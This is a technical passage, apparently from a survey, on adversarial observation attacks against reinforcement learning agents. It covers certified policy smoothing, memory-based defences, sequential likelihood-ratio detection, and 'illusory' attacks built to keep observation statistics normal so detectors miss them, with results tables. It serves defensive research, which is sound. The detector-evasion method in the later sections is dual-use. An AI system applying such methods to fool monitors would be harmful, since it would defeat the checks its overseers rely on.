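The budgets are small compared with those in other tests. An attack that changes every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 1/255 for 100 frames uses a total budget of about 3.3. Setting σ equal to that budget would mean adding noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image. The step-by-step guarantee for Pong covers this attack. Policy smoothing is better suited to an attacker who makes larger changes to a few frames.

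It also works poorly for long episodes. Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantee didn't scale to a full game of Pong, probably because the proof has to allow for tasks in which one early disturbance decides the outcome, while a missed ball in Pong loses one point. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates a lower limit on the average reward directly by optimisation, instead of deriving it from the probability of reaching each score.

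### Why the victim may need a memory

An agent under attack can't be sure where it is from its current observation, but it may be able to work this out from its past actions. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper shows how much this can matter, using a small environment in which the attacker can replace any state with any other.

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, reward 0 | go to 2, reward 1 |
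| 2 | go to 3, reward 1 | stay, reward 0 |
| 3 | go to 2, reward 1 | go to 1, reward 0 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the policy that is best without an attacker earns 100. Under attack it earns 0, because the attacker can always show the agent a state that calls for the other action. An agent that chooses at random earns 50 with or without the attack. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy is best from every state under attack.

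An agent that counts its own steps can do far better. If it takes action 2 twice, it ends up in state 2 wherever it started. If it then takes action 1 forever, it earns a reward of 1 at every step. This plan is worth at least 98 from any starting state, and the attacker can't interfere with it because the agent ignores its observations.

Most tasks are too unpredictable for that, so the agent has to combine its history with observations it can't fully trust. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this in their earlier grid world, where false positions had led the victim into a trap. A controller with just eight internal memory states almost eliminated the effect. However, the attacker's rule was fixed and known in advance, which a real defender couldn't rely on.

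They also tested recurrent agents on four simulated robots. The table gives each agent's lowest average score under six kinds of attack. The step-by-step defence trains the agent to react less to small changes.

| Defence | Hopper | Walker | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| Memory only | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| Step-by-step defence only | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
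| Training against an attacker | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| The same, with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| The same, with memory and step-by-step defence | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

Memory alone helped little, presumably because an agent trained without an attacker doesn't learn to discount its observations. With attacker training, memory helped on all four robots, although the scores varied a lot between episodes. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the step-by-step defence alone helped more than attacker training and memory together, and combining all three worked best on all four robots.

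### Testing whole sequences

The defender can also use time to find evidence of an attack. An attack that chooses each false observation separately can produce a sequence that the real environment wouldn't. For example, a car's reported position might jump 4 metres when the car could have moved only 1, even though each position is plausible on its own.

The sequential likelihood-ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, adds up such clues. Let P₀ be the probability of an observation without an attack, given everything before it, and P₁ its probability under an attack. After each observation *oₜ*, the defender updates a running total:

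Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + log [P₁(oₜ) / P₀(oₜ)].

A defender can accumulate evidence over time with a sequential probability ratio test, which adds up the log-likelihood ratio of attack to no attack at each step. The defender raises an alarm if the total reaches an upper threshold, concludes that there is no attack if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise keeps observing. Suppose small backward jumps occur in 10% of steps normally and 40% under attack. Each step with a jump adds log 4, or about 1.39, and each step without one subtracts about 0.41. For false-alarm and missed-attack rates of about 1% each, the thresholds are roughly 4.6 and −4.6. Under attack, the total rises by 0.31 per step on average, so the alarm comes after about 15 steps, even though no single jump is unusual.

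A defender seldom knows P₁, so a practical detector learns how the environment normally behaves, scores how badly each new observation fits, and adds up how far the scores exceed their normal level. But if an attack leaves the probabilities of whole sequences unchanged, every term in the test is zero and no detector can do better than guessing.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies how much an attacker must give up to stay hidden. In its one-step example, the environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and state B with probability 2/3, and the victim has to choose the right action for the state it sees. Without an attack, the victim's expected return is 1. An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state and cuts this to 0. However, the victim then sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, and will eventually notice.

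To stay hidden, the attacker has to show A and B in their usual proportions. It can do this by showing B whenever the state is A, and showing A in half of the episodes where the state is B. The victim then sees A a third of the time, as normal, but its observation is correct in only a third of episodes, and its return is 1/6. If wrong actions earn nothing, these figures imply a reward of 2 for the right action in A and 1/2 in B. If both rewards were 1, the victim's return under this attack would be 1/3.

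Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested defenses against large perturbations in four simulated control tasks. Robust training helped little against perturbations of this size. Policy smoothing improved the victims' results by 15% on average, and alternating training by 8%. Detection worked much better against ordinary attacks, and the detector raised false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes. The next table compares Zhang and colleagues' planning attack with one that limits how detectable it is.

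| Task | Score, no attack | Score, ordinary attack | Detected | Score, hidden attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

Staying hidden reduced the attacker's damage by about a third in three tasks and hardly at all in CartPole. Detection therefore limits an attacker's options but doesn't make the agent safe. The detector was at a disadvantage, because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the hidden attack to the detector's sensitivity and gave the attacker the environment's exact dynamics. In HalfCheetah, the attack set off fewer alarms than normal episodes did. Its false observations may have fitted the expected dynamics better than real ones. If so, a detector that also flagged suspiciously good fits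 might catch the attack.

Ten people also watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked any that seemed different from a normal example. They marked 81% of the videos of the ordinary planning attack, 32% of those of the hidden attack and 34% of those with no attack. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but a modest difference could easily go undetected with only ten people.

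An alarm is useful only if the agent can respond to it. Franzmeyer and colleagues' adjusted scores count every detected attack as a complete failure for the attacker, but a car that detects false observations in fast traffic still has to choose an action. Plan2Cleanse responds to a backdoor trigger by simulating other actions, but this requires knowing the true state, which false observations hide. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the channels that carry observations as well as improving detectors. This protection would include secure timestamps, which can expose an old reading but can't show that a sensor's current reading is true.
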